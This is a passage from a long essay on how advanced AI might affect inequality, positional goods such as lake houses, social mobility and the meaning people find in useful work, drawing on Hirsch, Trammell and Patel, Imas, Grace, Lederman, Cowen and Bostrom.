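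The other nine families have still gained a great deal, because they can buy ten times as much of anything whose price has not risen. So Hirsch is too pessimistic if he means that growth achieves nothing. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, attributes to Hirsch the claim that growth only raises the prices of scarce positional goods, and calls that claim fallacious. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons but finds Hirsch "needlessly gloomy" about it.

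In the last column of the table, machines do all the work, so wages disappear and only capital brings in an income. The shareholder's family now wins the house, and the retired couple's offer sets the rent at about $180,000. The surgeon's family can offer $15,000 and the nurse's nothing. A basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would meet the material needs of the nurse's family but would not get them the house. With $100,000 a year for each family, hers would have more than it earns today, and its best offer would rise from today's $18,000 to $30,000. But the rent would be $210,000, so its offer would fall from nearly half the rent to a seventh of it.

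Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that real economies would move the same way once machines could fully replace workers. Until now, they say, capital and labour have needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. With robots that need no human hands, accumulating capital would no longer have these effects. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If incomes came only from capital, they would be at least roughly as unequal as wealth is now. Owning an ordinary home would not help much, because the very rich might bid up the price of "the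 world's most beautiful beach" but would have no interest in family houses around Kansas City.

### Frozen positions

In the first two income columns, the nurse's daughter could become a surgeon and win the house. The writer L Rudolf L argues that AI able to replace all labour would make this kind of rise impossible. Scott Alexander sets out the argument and replies to it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. According to the argument, people without money now rise mostly by working or starting a business, and AI would do both better than they could. Everyone would also have equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same return. If one family starts with $1 million and another with $100 million, and both fortunes grow a thousandfold, the second family is still a hundred times richer. Families that were richer when AI replaced human labour would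 stay richer, and so would their heirs.

L Rudolf L accepts that everyone might live well in such a world. The best case would be "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. But nearly everyone would lose the chance to change their place in society, or society itself, through their own actions. People would be important because of what they or their relatives had done before advanced AI arrived, much as medieval families traced their rank to an ancestor's part in a battle.

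Trammell and Patel expect gaps in wealth to widen rather than stay fixed, because the rich tend to save more and can buy into private companies that small investors can't reach. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 4%, the first will be 2.6 times as large after a century. Someone who saves more than a richer neighbour would still eventually overtake them, but the nurse would have to do this starting from her basic income, against people with a long head start and better investments.

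Both forecasts assume that the owners' property survives. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, lists the assumptions Trammell and Patel's argument needs, including that wealth passes securely to descendants, that machines become true substitutes for all labour, and that the universe goes on supporting humans at all. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it is unimaginative to think shares held before superintelligence would still entitle anyone to a galaxy afterwards. These objections weaken the prediction that today's shareholders will keep their advantage. They help the nurse less, because she would have no obvious advantage either if force or political favour, rather than property, decided who got the lake house.

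Alexander offers a more hopeful reason for doubt. Voters who tolerate great fortunes while capitalism drives growth may be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A high enough wealth tax would keep the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, so old fortunes would shrink relative to everything else. He thinks governments are fairly likely to intervene. Such intervention depends on voters still having power over governments that no longer need their work.

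### What people could still sell

The freeze also assumes that human work becomes worthless, but Imas (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, gives a reason in *What will be scarce?* to think some of it will keep its value. Machines can easily make coffee, and Starbucks spent years automating its shops and cutting staff. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and good seats persuaded customers to stay. Imas argues that before factories separated products from their makers, buyers knew the weaver or baker, and that relationship was part of what they bought. When machines can make almost any product cheaply, people may spend their extra income on that relationship again.

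Starbucks is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy. Comfortable seats have nothing to do with human labour, and the machines that disappointed customers were far cruder than the ones Imas is writing about. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* describes experiments that test more directly whether people prefer human-made work. People valued art labelled as human-made more than art labelled as AI-made, and the bias against AI persisted even when it had only assisted a human artist. Since the label alone changed people's judgment, better machines would not necessarily remove the preference. But people might lose it over time, just as most have stopped minding that their clothes are factory-made.

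If Imas is right, the surgeon and the nurse could earn something from the shareholder after all, by providing care, lessons, performances or company that the shareholder wants from a human. But Velikov, in *What Will Be Scarce?*, a summary of the essay, notes that its claim is narrower than it may sound. This kind of work could grow a lot while workers' share of total income still fell, and poorer countries that rely on making standard goods for rich ones might do badly. The nurse could therefore earn a decent wage and still always be outbid for the lake house.

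### Paying more because others can't have it

Part of Imas's argument rests on a less attractive human trait. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it. In their model, the most a person will pay is

*v* + *α* × (*w* − *v*),

where *v* is what the thing is worth to that person in itself, *w* is what it is worth to the excluded person who wants it most, and *α* measures the taste for superiority. The second term applies only if *w* is larger than *v*. Suppose a shirt is worth $4 to Ann and $7 to Ben, who isn't allowed to buy one. If Ann's *α* is 0.5, she will pay $5.50. The extra $1.50 comes entirely from Ben's disappointment.

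The researchers tested this in four experiments. In all but the second, people stated the most they would pay for an item, and the researchers then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that price bought the item at that price, so nobody could gain by understating their maximum.

| Study | Participants | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118, in a laboratory | Dice barred some people in each group from buying a custom T-shirt | The median offer was $5 with exclusion and $2.50 without |
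| 2 | 274, in a laboratory | Dice barred some people from an auction for one T-shirt | Average bids were $0.78 higher with exclusion; the average across the study was $1.41 |
| 3 | 446, online | One, two or three coin flips decided how many of three others could be barred from buying an art print | Going from one flip to three raised offers by $0.68, about 19%, if the others wanted the print at least as much |
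| 4 | 100, online | People made one offer for if everyone could buy the print, and one for if only 60 chosen at random could | The median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

Willingness to pay rises by about half when people learn that others will be excluded. The paper's introduction reports a rise of nearly 50% in the first study, presumably using the average, and the median in the fourth study also rose by 50%. The effect in the third study was smaller. Chicago Booth's *What Drives Our Desire for Exclusivity?* gives the premium as "50 percent or more". According to Velikov's summary, willingness to pay "roughly doubles", but that is true only of the median in the first study.

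That third study is the best evidence about the motive. When participants knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did, extra exclusion had no significant effect on their offers. A general belief that rare things are better would have raised offers however much the others wanted the print. When the others wanted it at least as much as they did, 51% of participants offered more as the possible exclusion grew, 29% didn't change their offer and 20% offered less.

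The experiments show that sellers can make a good exclusive even when they could easily supply it to everyone. In the fourth study, a seller would have made more profit by turning away 40% of customers at random than by selling to everyone, but only if each print cost at least $2 to supply. So if AI makes most goods extremely cheap to produce, sellers may have less reason to ration them, at least where buyers are like the participants in these experiments. Those participants were students and online workers spending a few dollars of an experimenter's money, so we can't infer from their choices how much anyone would pay to keep others away from a lake.

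### Separate rankings and basic needs

A single ranking has only one first place, but people can create more rankings. Willemyns discusses this in *At least you're likable*, in reply to Imas, using the example of "Nosedive", a television drama in which everyone competes on the same personal score. Willemyns blames the misery of that world on its "single master ranking" and doubts that a society that prized human company would have to produce one. A town of 1,000 people with one contest has one winner, but if it has 200 choirs, gardens, chess clubs and football teams, up to 200 people can be the best at something, and most people will choose an activity they are good at.

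This works only if people care more about their standing in their own field than about how the fields compare. If the whole town agrees that football matters and gardening doesn't, everyone is back in a single ranking. Attention is also limited, so if everyone started a separate contest, the winners would have no audience. Still, people already largely live this way. A respected church organist may never think about how organists' incomes compare with those of the rest of the country. Separate rankings don't help with the lake house, though, because the organist and the footballer still have to bid against each other for it in dollars.

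The other main reply is that rank matters little once people have what they need. Much of the online argument about "post-scarcity", the idea that AI will provide plenty for everyone, confuses needs with rank. Sceptics point out that there will never be enough status, land or energy for everyone to have all they want, and some add health to the list. Health doesn't belong there, because curing one person's heart disease takes no health away from anyone else, and people who are well need only steady upkeep. Energy and land are limited, but a person can have enough of them to live well. Status is different because one person can't rise in a ranking unless someone else falls.

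Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". It argues that even if a few oligarchs end up owning everything, some will give part of it away. Dario Amodei has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst case it describes is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, with little reason to mind that a neighbour's moon is 20% bigger. This is a fair point about rank, but it relies on a few people keeping promises that nobody can enforce. It also treats wealth as if it bought only luxuries. If money could buy greater intelligence or a much longer life, and these stayed expensive, poorer people would be worse off in ways that have nothing to do with envy.

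### A loss or a transfer

If a lake house passes from a surgeon's family to a shareholder's and both would enjoy it equally, the total enjoyment stays the same. The same is true of rank. If ten families are ranked from 1 to 10, their ranks add up to 55 whoever comes first. Even the loss of social mobility that L Rudolf L fears mostly moves value from some people to others. A nurse's daughter might have a 10% chance of getting the house in a mobile society and no chance in a frozen one, but someone else's chance would then be higher by the same amount.

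So an estimate of humanity's losses from AI should not count the full value of every exclusive good that someone loses. In the expected-value example earlier, the survivors' world was worth 90 out of 100. Anyone who lowers it to 90 because most people can't afford a lake house should add back what the houses are worth to those who can. This doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave no one to own the houses.

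Some losses remain after this correction. If a developer drains the lake, or the last person who can sing a traditional song dies without teaching it, nobody receives what the others have lost. Competition can also waste effort. Hirsch described people spending more and more years in education to get jobs that once required fewer, while the number of good jobs stayed the same. AI might reduce that waste, because people who can't improve their position by working have no reason to exhaust themselves trying. But they would also lose the hope of rising, and since many people can have that hope at once, its disappearance would be a loss to all of them.

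Exclusion from things that could be copied is harder to count. If a machine could make Ben a shirt for nothing, barring him from having one would cost him $7 of value and give Ann $1.50 worth of pleasure. If ten people felt as Ann does, their pleasure would add up to $15, and a simple sum would favour excluding Ben. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended utilitarianism, avoided such results by refusing to count antisocial preferences such as envy and malice. On his approach, Ben's exclusion counts only as a loss. Anyone who counts all preferences equally has to accept that excluding one person can make the world better.

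Concentrated ownership is probably the largest loss that remains. Suppose ten families each own a house on a lake, and each family gets 1 unit of benefit from its house. Over time, one very rich family buys all ten. If each additional house benefits that family half as much as the one before, it gets just under 2 units from houses that used to provide 10. The families who sold were paid and may be content, but everyone who would have bought or rented a house there later loses out. Auctioning the houses doesn't prevent this because bids are made in dollars, and an extra dollar matters much less to the richest family than to a nurse's family.

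More production can't solve this, but sharing can help. The ten families in the first example could each have the house for about five weeks a year. Taxing the surgeon would not achieve that by itself. Tyssedal makes the general point with an example of ten people competing for three attractive jobs. Cutting back the education of the best qualified may change who gets the jobs, but there are still only three. Hirsch suggested sharing out positional goods. In the University of Ferrara's collection, his son Donald considers doing this with vouchers, using scarce road space in London as an example. If people may sell their vouchers, everyone starts equal and can choose what they value most, but poorer people will probably sell, and the rich will again have most of the road. Banning sales keeps access equal but leaves some people with a voucher they would rather have exchanged for something else.

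## The view that surviving could still cost most of what people value

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, worries about losses that would benefit no one. In *The Other Side of the Tidal Wave* (2023), a very short post, she put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at about 10 to 20%. She felt more distressed than that risk alone would explain, because she found it hard to imagine life not going "kind of off the rails" even if everyone survived.

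Grace listed what she expected advanced AI to end or badly disrupt: writing, explaining things to people, friendships in which people can be useful to each other, pride in one's skills, thinking, learning, working out how to achieve things, and making things. Nearly all of these are things people do rather than own, so a higher income wouldn't protect them. Her last item was keeping track of what is conscious and what isn't, which is easy now because a friend has feelings and a washing machine doesn't. Machines that talk like friends would make this much harder. Grace did not trust that the replacements for any of these things would be good, or that people could reverse the change.

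Simple arithmetic shows how a person could reasonably be more distressed than the risk of extinction alone would justify. If Grace's present life counts as 100 and death as 0, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 points from dying. The expected loss from surviving is 0.9 times whatever a survivor loses, which is greater than 10 once a survivor would lose more than about 11 points. At a 20% chance of extinction, the threshold is 25 points. Grace gave no figure for survivors' loss, but someone who shares her probabilities and expects to lose a third of what makes life good if humanity survives should expect most of their loss to come from survival. This calculation leaves out future generations and counts only one person's stakes.

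### The argument in steps

Grace's post mostly describes a feeling, but it and her comments below it contain the parts of an argument:

1. Many of the activities people value most depend on a need for human effort.
2. Superhuman AI will remove most of that need.
3. Nobody has tested what would replace those activities.
4. People may be unable to reverse the change.
5. The people whose lives would change have not agreed to it.

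The conclusion is that people could survive and still lose most of what they value, and that they have good reason to fear this.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, and so is step 5 once someone defines what would count as agreement. Step 1 mixes facts with values. Psychologists could find out whether people stop enjoying an activity when nobody needs it, but whether the activity is then worth less is a value judgment.

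The conclusion also depends on two value judgments that aren't on the list. One is that gains such as cures and wealth would not make up for the losses. The other is that it is wrong to transform people's lives without their agreement, even if they end up better off. Someone could accept all the facts and reject both judgments. Several commenters replied that people adapt or that Grace was merely attached to the familiar.

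Steps 3 and 4 are much stronger together than apart. An untested replacement might be wonderful, and people lose little by trying it if they can go back to the old way. If they can't, trying it puts their whole way of life at risk.

### Lost usefulness and skill

Suppose a man's car breaks down at night and he rings a friend, who gets out of bed and drives forty minutes to fetch him. If a machine could arrive in five minutes, the friend could still come, but the man would have no reason to ring him. If he rang anyway, both would know the journey was only for company. They might still be close, but one of the ordinary ways people show they matter to each other would be gone.

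*Does meaning require authorship?* gives a general version of this worry, arguing that many people find their lives meaningful through "being a cause, not just enjoying the results". A doctor wants to save lives, and a teacher wants to shape the next generation. The essay's concern is that what people do "will stop mattering" even if they still have plenty to do, so a longer list of hobbies would not help.

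Only some activities on Grace's list depend on usefulness in this way. People learn languages they will never need and play chess although a phone can beat them. Discovery depends instead on nobody having the answer yet. One commenter on Grace's post cherished "grappling with new territory" and felt that knowing a machine could supply the answer at once would corrupt the experience. So step 1 is most convincing for helping and discovering, and much less so for learning and making things.

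People can also lose a skill without feeling useless. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), a programmer explains why AI came to seem alarming after years of optimism. The programmer never worried about finding meaning without work, after happily spending a period of unemployment reading, writing code and seeing friends. The alarm came partly from watching other people stop thinking for themselves. Many now give an AI system a rough list of points and let it write the essay, believing that they have already done the thinking. The programmer argues that "writing is thinking", so they have handed over most of it. The same has happened in software engineering, where giving instructions to a coding agent takes much less skill than programming did and leaves people with little to learn.

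This is one person's observation of two kinds of work, with no measurements. Programmers who direct AI agents may also be learning other things, such as how to specify a system precisely or find mistakes in code they didn't write. But if the programmer is right, lost skill makes step 4 more likely. A society that wanted to write its own software again would need people who could still do it and teach others. The loss would also be hard to notice, because people who have stopped reasoning carefully are less able to judge how much worse their reasoning has become.

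### Mathematics as an early case

Mathematics already offers an example of step 2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge worked with Claude, the company's AI system, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which no human has read in full. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

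Mathematicians were already divided before this proof. On 1 October, a mathematician writing on a blog about computer-checked mathematics was "extremely excited" about the field's future but reported that many colleagues were upset, and that some seemed to be grieving for "something much beloved to them" (Xena, *To grieve, or not to grieve?*, 2026). After the proof, Pagel called her article *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) "an existential crisis of a post".

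The mathematician Terence Tao has also said that "some things are being lost", while welcoming what AI makes possible. McBurnett reports that Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding the right proof rather than just the first one. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem whether or not anyone understands why it is true, but people can't delegate the understanding that De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof.

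This leaves mathematicians with something worth doing, though it may not be what drew them to the subject. If AI also becomes better at explaining proofs, a mathematician might spend a happy career reading superb explanations and never be the first to discover anything. Mathematicians are also unusual. They chose a profession that gives its highest honours for solving what nobody else could, and many of them love the work. Their grief is good evidence that AI can take away something people value deeply, but it is little evidence of how a cashier would feel about losing their job.

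### Grief and overall loss

In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks whether the end of all necessary work would be "an irreparable loss of value in human life". The prospect has given him fits of dread about once a week since ChatGPT appeared. He considers the best case, in which AI kills nobody and everyone has what they need. He accepts that how to share the gains is a more important practical question.

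Lederman begins with discovery, which he grew up thinking of as one of the best things a person could do. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he was devastated to find that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier. "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again", Lederman writes, and if machines discover every idea first, no human can live a life of discovery.

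Lederman used to find this a persuasive reason for dread, but he changed his mind after imagining that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think this made Fleming's life any worse, because he still saved a huge number of people. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as understanding, joy or the end of a disease.

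The example works only because the aliens, who found penicillin first, kept it to themselves, so Fleming's patients still needed him. An AI system that found the drug first would presumably also treat the patients, and they would no longer need Fleming. The example shows that being first matters little in itself, but in a world of superhuman AI the human discoverer would also lose the useful consequences of the discovery.

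Lederman concedes more when he turns to usefulness. He thinks meeting other people's needs is good in itself and makes the helper's own life go better. In what he calls a "post-instrumental" world, machines would meet every important need, and he thinks everyone should agree that something of value would be lost. "Hardline pessimists" believe nothing could make up for that loss. In support of their view, Lederman cites the young Karl Marx, whose 1844 notebooks describe people coming to recognise themselves in one another by producing what others need. On that view, people who no longer had to produce anything for each other could never fully realise their nature.

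Lederman disagrees with the hardliners, partly because so much work is miserable. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about leaving his job, cycling to Tibet and doing as he pleased, which became hugely popular among overworked young people in China. Lederman also sees a kind of narcissism in regretting the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. That charge is fair against someone who would keep people ill so that doctors had patients, but not against a doctor who is delighted by the cure and still misses being needed.

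Lederman's position is close to that doctor's. He compares his feelings to those of people in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where his in-laws live. The local dialects have words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation, and every hundred yards of the path behind one village to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people don't speak the dialect, and they drive up too fast to name anything. The older people grieve for what has gone, but they don't wish to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks a world where people's work isn't needed could likewise be much better overall and still give people good reason to grieve. In a comment below the essay, he attributes many people's dislike of the best case to "personal grief" rather than to any sound reason for thinking it worse than the present.

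He therefore accepts the losses that Grace fears, but he expects love, friendship, art and freely chosen challenges to more than make up for them. He doubts, however, that he would know how to be proud of such a life himself.

The valley differs from an AI transition in ways that support Grace's side. The villagers lost their dialects over generations, and they could see what they were getting in return, such as washing machines and reliable meals. Lederman notes that AI might bring a century of change in a decade or less. His deepest worry also has no parallel in the valley. Today he understands enough science and art to feel that he has a small part in humanity's joint efforts, but he fears that the machines' projects would be as alien to him as human work is to a cockroach. Even someone who hated their job, or never had one, could lose that sense of taking part.

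### Being moved without being asked

Grace's other complaint is about who decides. In a comment on her 2023 post, she called it "a red flag" for very powerful processes to replace everything in people's lives while those people concentrate on not dying. She thought people would be much less calm about a smaller change that felt real to them, such as "being forced to move to New York City". She made this the subject of a June 2024 post, *What if a tech company forced you to move to NYC?*, which begins by remarking how "chill" people can be about futures in which AI doesn't cause extinction.

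Suppose a company tells a teacher in a small Ohio town that it will move her to Manhattan next month, where she will have a higher income, better doctors and far more to do in the evenings. She would probably ask about her choir, her garden and her mother, who lives two streets away. She would also be furious, possibly for two separate reasons.

One is about her welfare. The company doesn't know what matters to her, so its plan probably leaves out things that no income figure measures. Her refusal is evidence that the move would be bad for her, but other evidence could outweigh it, such as an extremely good forecast that within two years she would be happier in Manhattan than she has ever been.

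Even given the forecast, she would still have her other reason, which is that it is her life and the company has no right to rearrange it without asking her. Here consent matters in itself, regardless of what it reveals about her welfare. Grace's phrase "a red flag" fits the first reason better, because a red flag warns of danger, but the force in Grace's example also raises the second. A sufficiently wise and kind AI system might remove the danger by understanding exactly what the teacher needs, but it would still have to ask her and accept a refusal to respect her right to decide.

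One commenter told Grace that a forced move to New York wouldn't bother them much and might even be exciting, especially now that friends can keep in touch by video. This is some evidence against her guess that people are calm only because the future feels remote. But the commenter's willingness to move doesn't give the company permission to move the teacher.

The comparison understates the problem in one way, because the teacher's town was still there for her to return to, and AI might change every town at once. But it also overstates the problem. The company singles her out and uses force, whereas much of AI's effect on people's lives will come from other people's free choices. Lederman describes villagers born around 1910 who did their laundry at public fountains, saw their grandchildren grow up with washing machines, and grieved for the gossip they had lost. Nobody wronged them by buying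 a washing machine. If everyone who lost something could veto a change, hardly anything could change, and sick people would have to wait for a cure until those who liked the world as it was agreed.

The argument from consent is more plausible if consent means something weaker than a veto. People could insist on a collective decision before a change becomes irreversible, or on a way to opt out. Another commenter on the 2023 post imagined superintelligent machines leaving the existing civilisation alone and building a new one, in Antarctica or in space, that people could choose to join.

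People might also give away control freely, one decision at a time. The programmer in *The Education of a Doomer* expects people to hand power to AI willingly because they believe it will do a better job, and thinks they will be right. Competition would push them the same way. Someone might gladly let an AI system choose a doctor, then manage a pension, then advise on how to vote, without agreeing to a world in which humans decide nothing important. Agreeing to each step is only weak consent to the result if nobody could see where the steps led, and weaker still if nobody can reverse them.

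### Worse than sudden death

A few people draw a much more extreme conclusion. One commenter thought a world of commoditised human skills would be worse in many ways than sudden death, explaining that being useful and able to change the world was "essential to my ability to enjoy life". Another reader asked whether this was just a wish to win at other people's expense. The commenter replied that being useful doesn't require anyone else to lose ("My laptop is useful and so am I") and that they wanted to live in a history shaped by actual people.

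These losses would be serious, but Grace's argument doesn't show that they would be worse than dying, because it compares survival with life as it is now. If present life is worth 100 and death 0, someone who lost 70 points would lose most of what they value but still be at 30. Survival would be worse than death only if what remained were bad enough to make life not worth living, and Grace doesn't predict that in any of the five steps. If nobody has tested the replacements, nobody knows that they would be that bad. The steps about permanence and consent apply even more strongly to death, since nobody recovers from it and most people have certainly not agreed to it. Death would also end people's usefulness to their friends.

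The commenter could close much of the gap by adding that a person who isn't useful can't enjoy anything else. Losing usefulness would then also take away the pleasure of friendship, music and food, and frustration might make the remaining life worse than nothing. That may be true of the commenter, but it isn't true of everyone. One reader of Lederman's essay reported being happy after more than four years of retirement spent on films, books, video games and social media, without looking for meaning in them. The sudden death of all humanity would also kill people who, like this reader, can be happy without being useful.

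People can share most of Grace's fears and still rank the outcomes in the opposite order. Another commenter on her post had spent years learning software that is now obsolete, and felt their motivation to learn and create fading. They doubted that even a good outcome would preserve the sense of purpose people get from scarcity. But they would choose "a grand theme park full of delightful experience machines" over the present world with all its sorrows, and would certainly choose it over extinction.

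## The view that the losses are tolerable or will be made good

Someone who would choose the theme park over extinction might still expect to be sad there. Others are more hopeful. Some think humans will adapt to what they lose, and some think new goods will outweigh the ones they lose. Some expect communities to keep what they value most by agreeing to live without AI. Others suspect that people fear these losses mainly because they are attached to what is familiar.

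### Adaptation

Chess is the usual example of people enjoying something that machines do better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yet Chess.com, where people play online, grew from one million members in 2010 to 100 million in 2022, according to *Chess Stats*. Averre (2026) reports in *Chess is booming* that the site had more than 277 million members in November 2026, with almost 2.8 billion games played in that year's third quarter.

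These totals exaggerate how many people play chess with each other. In early 2026 only about one member in 26 used the site on an average day. In February 2023, 45% of the games were against the computer, based on figures in *Chess Boom Hits New Heights With 1 Billion Games Played In February* (2023). Averre also attributes the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, so the growth is weak evidence of how players feel about machines. But *State of Chess* (2026) counts more than 23 million games between two humans on a single day in February 2026, so millions of people plainly still enjoy chess even though machines play it better.

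Nobody needed those games, though, so chess is weak evidence about activities that people value for being useful. A hobby that is also useful falls between the two, and Clark describes one. Clark's main hobby for ten years has been writing the newsletter *Import AI*, and machines "can obviously do all of it". Clark keeps writing it, partly because an AI system can build on the notes and tastes accumulated there. The hobby is still useful, but mainly to someone who directs AI systems.

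Evidence about losing paid work is mixed. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, cites research showing that people who lose their jobs become significantly more likely to die. She also cites a randomised trial of a guaranteed income as evidence that extra money doesn't necessarily improve well-being in the long run. But Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reports research in which lower-income workers felt more purpose after they retired.

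If AI ends most jobs and everyone has a secure income, retirement is probably a better comparison than unemployment. Workers laid off today lose pay and standing while most people around them still work. Retirees have a pension, a respectable reason to be at home, and friends who are free in the daytime. But they can also look back on forty years of being needed, which a twenty-year-old whom nobody will ever employ can't do. The comparison is also limited because neither retirees nor laid-off workers have lived in a world where machines could do volunteer work too.

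Stevenson, an economist, separates happiness from meaning. Across countries, average life satisfaction rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000. But in polls covering 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose, and differences in religious belief accounted for the gap. When the Japanese government asked people how much *ikigai* they felt, volunteering and community life mattered much more than income.

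This should encourage anyone who fears a life without a job, because people can find purpose in things that AI need not take away. It also means a rich AI economy won't supply purpose automatically. Stevenson notes that Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, with most of the fall before the pandemic.

She offers housework as a precedent for losing work to machines. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the hard labour, but at first people came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Many felt that this work had lost its point, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Many women then found other roles, and the share in paid work rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. This took decades, and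 paid work was one of the main new sources of purpose, so people will have to find others if AI does nearly all of it.

Marinescu thinks attitude can do much to make a life meaningful. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and enjoys music and trees. She argues that his outlook makes his life meaningful, whatever his job. But if a machine cleaned the toilets first, he could still enjoy the trees, while his care would no longer help the people who use the toilets. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Marinescu discusses, calls this the severance problem, in which automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world.

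The best objection to relying on adaptation is that people can adapt to things that are bad for them, so adaptation makes up for a loss only if the harm was mostly in how it felt. Stevenson describes women who built rich lives around family, neighbours and church while law and custom kept them from voting or opening a bank account. Their contentment didn't make those restrictions acceptable. Similarly, people who stop minding constant surveillance feel better, but whoever holds the recordings can still use them.

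### Replacement

Hardly anyone who knows what life was like in 1750 would go back to it. Industrialisation destroyed crafts, villages and habits that people loved, but it eventually brought longer lives, schooling and much more freedom. On this view, people who dread superhuman AI can list what they will lose because they already have it, while the goods that will replace it don't exist yet. A weaver in 1750 could not have looked forward to antibiotics or recorded music.

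Weavers who lived through industrialisation mostly didn't share in its gains. Between about 1760 and 1840, a period historians call Engels' pause, output per person in Britain rose while real wages barely moved. Stevenson points out that a typical person born as the new technology took off finished working before it had done much for people like them. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose little until the 1870s. The claim that industrialisation made up for its losses therefore rests mostly on gains to the weavers' great-grandchildren.

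AI might do better than British industrialisation because it could bring gains faster. If the gains came after eight years instead of eighty, most of the people who suffered the losses would live to enjoy them. But this depends on who receives the income. The British gains spread partly because workers organised and Parliament passed laws such as the Factory Act of 1833. People whose labour nobody needs would have less power to demand the same.

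What replaces a loss can disappoint people even when it seems better. Marinescu stresses that American women became less satisfied with their lives over several decades while their economic position improved, and that this happened to both working mothers and mothers at home. She suspects that society had begun to expect women to succeed at everything. Many women would still reject a return to the old restrictions, so a new way of life can be better overall even if it is harder to enjoy.

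#### A surplus of meaning

In his July 2026 talk, Cowen expects people to be "drenched in meaning", because they will have to rebuild nearly every human institution around AI, from charities to governments. He rejects the picture of people with nothing to do but play the flute or "pet a sheep". He imagines some people gathering data that machines lack, volunteering for medical experiments, and arguing about who has the right to rule, and others moving abroad to help, say, Peruvians adopt AI without losing what they want to keep. AI might do all of this better, but he thinks people will still want humans to listen to them.

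Cowen doesn't promise that the rebuilding will go well. He says that in Buffalo, New York, almost everything built before 1940 is gorgeous and almost everything built after the Second World War is ugly, even though a rich country built it. He also finds the pace tiring already. Each new AI model used to excite him, but they now arrive so often that he wants to ask the companies to "wait a week, please". He thinks AI will eventually give people more leisure, but at 64 he doesn't expect to see it unless AI greatly extends his life.

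Cowen's forecast should reassure people who fear being useless but disappoint those who want time to think. The work he describes also belongs to a transition, and it will run out if machines learn to rebuild institutions without human help and people stop caring whether a human is in charge.

#### After every problem is solved

Bostrom takes up that later stage in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world", in which technology is close to its limits and people govern themselves well. Losing paid work is the smaller change there. Much of what people do in their free time would also lose its practical point: a pill could keep them fit without exercise, and a machine could choose their clothes better than they could. Bostrom looks for things that would still make life worth living, and finds five:

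- pleasure, which could be far greater than it is now;
- rich experience, such as understanding something true or paying attention to something beautiful;
- activity that people do for its own sake;
- artificial purposes, which people adopt because pursuing them is worthwhile, as golfers adopt the aim of getting a ball into a hole with a club;
- ties to other people and traditions that require a particular person to act.

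People already care deeply about artificial purposes, as 23 million games of chess in a day suggest. These purposes are the easiest to mock because their difficulty is invented, as when a golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand. But golf can't replace rescuing someone who would otherwise drown, and neither could a game about rescue, because everyone would know that nobody was in danger.

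Purposes that depend on particular people survive better. If a dying man wants his daughter beside him, a machine with a perfect bedside manner can't take her place. A son who promised to tend his mother's grave can keep his promise only by tending it himself. These purposes are as serious as any people have now, and better technology doesn't weaken them. But they depend on people continuing to want each other rather than machines, and nothing on Bostrom's list guarantees that.

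### Communities that opt out

People who don't want the replacements might be able to refuse them together. The Amish, who number about 400,000 in North America, decide as communities which technologies to accept, and many of their children choose to stay. One commenter on Grace's 2023 post imagined humanity dividing into "bubbles" that change at different speeds, with AI protecting the slower bubbles from the faster ones. Members of a slow bubble could agree to work out the laws of physics for themselves. Anyone who wanted the answer could ask a machine, but would then have to keep it secret from the others.

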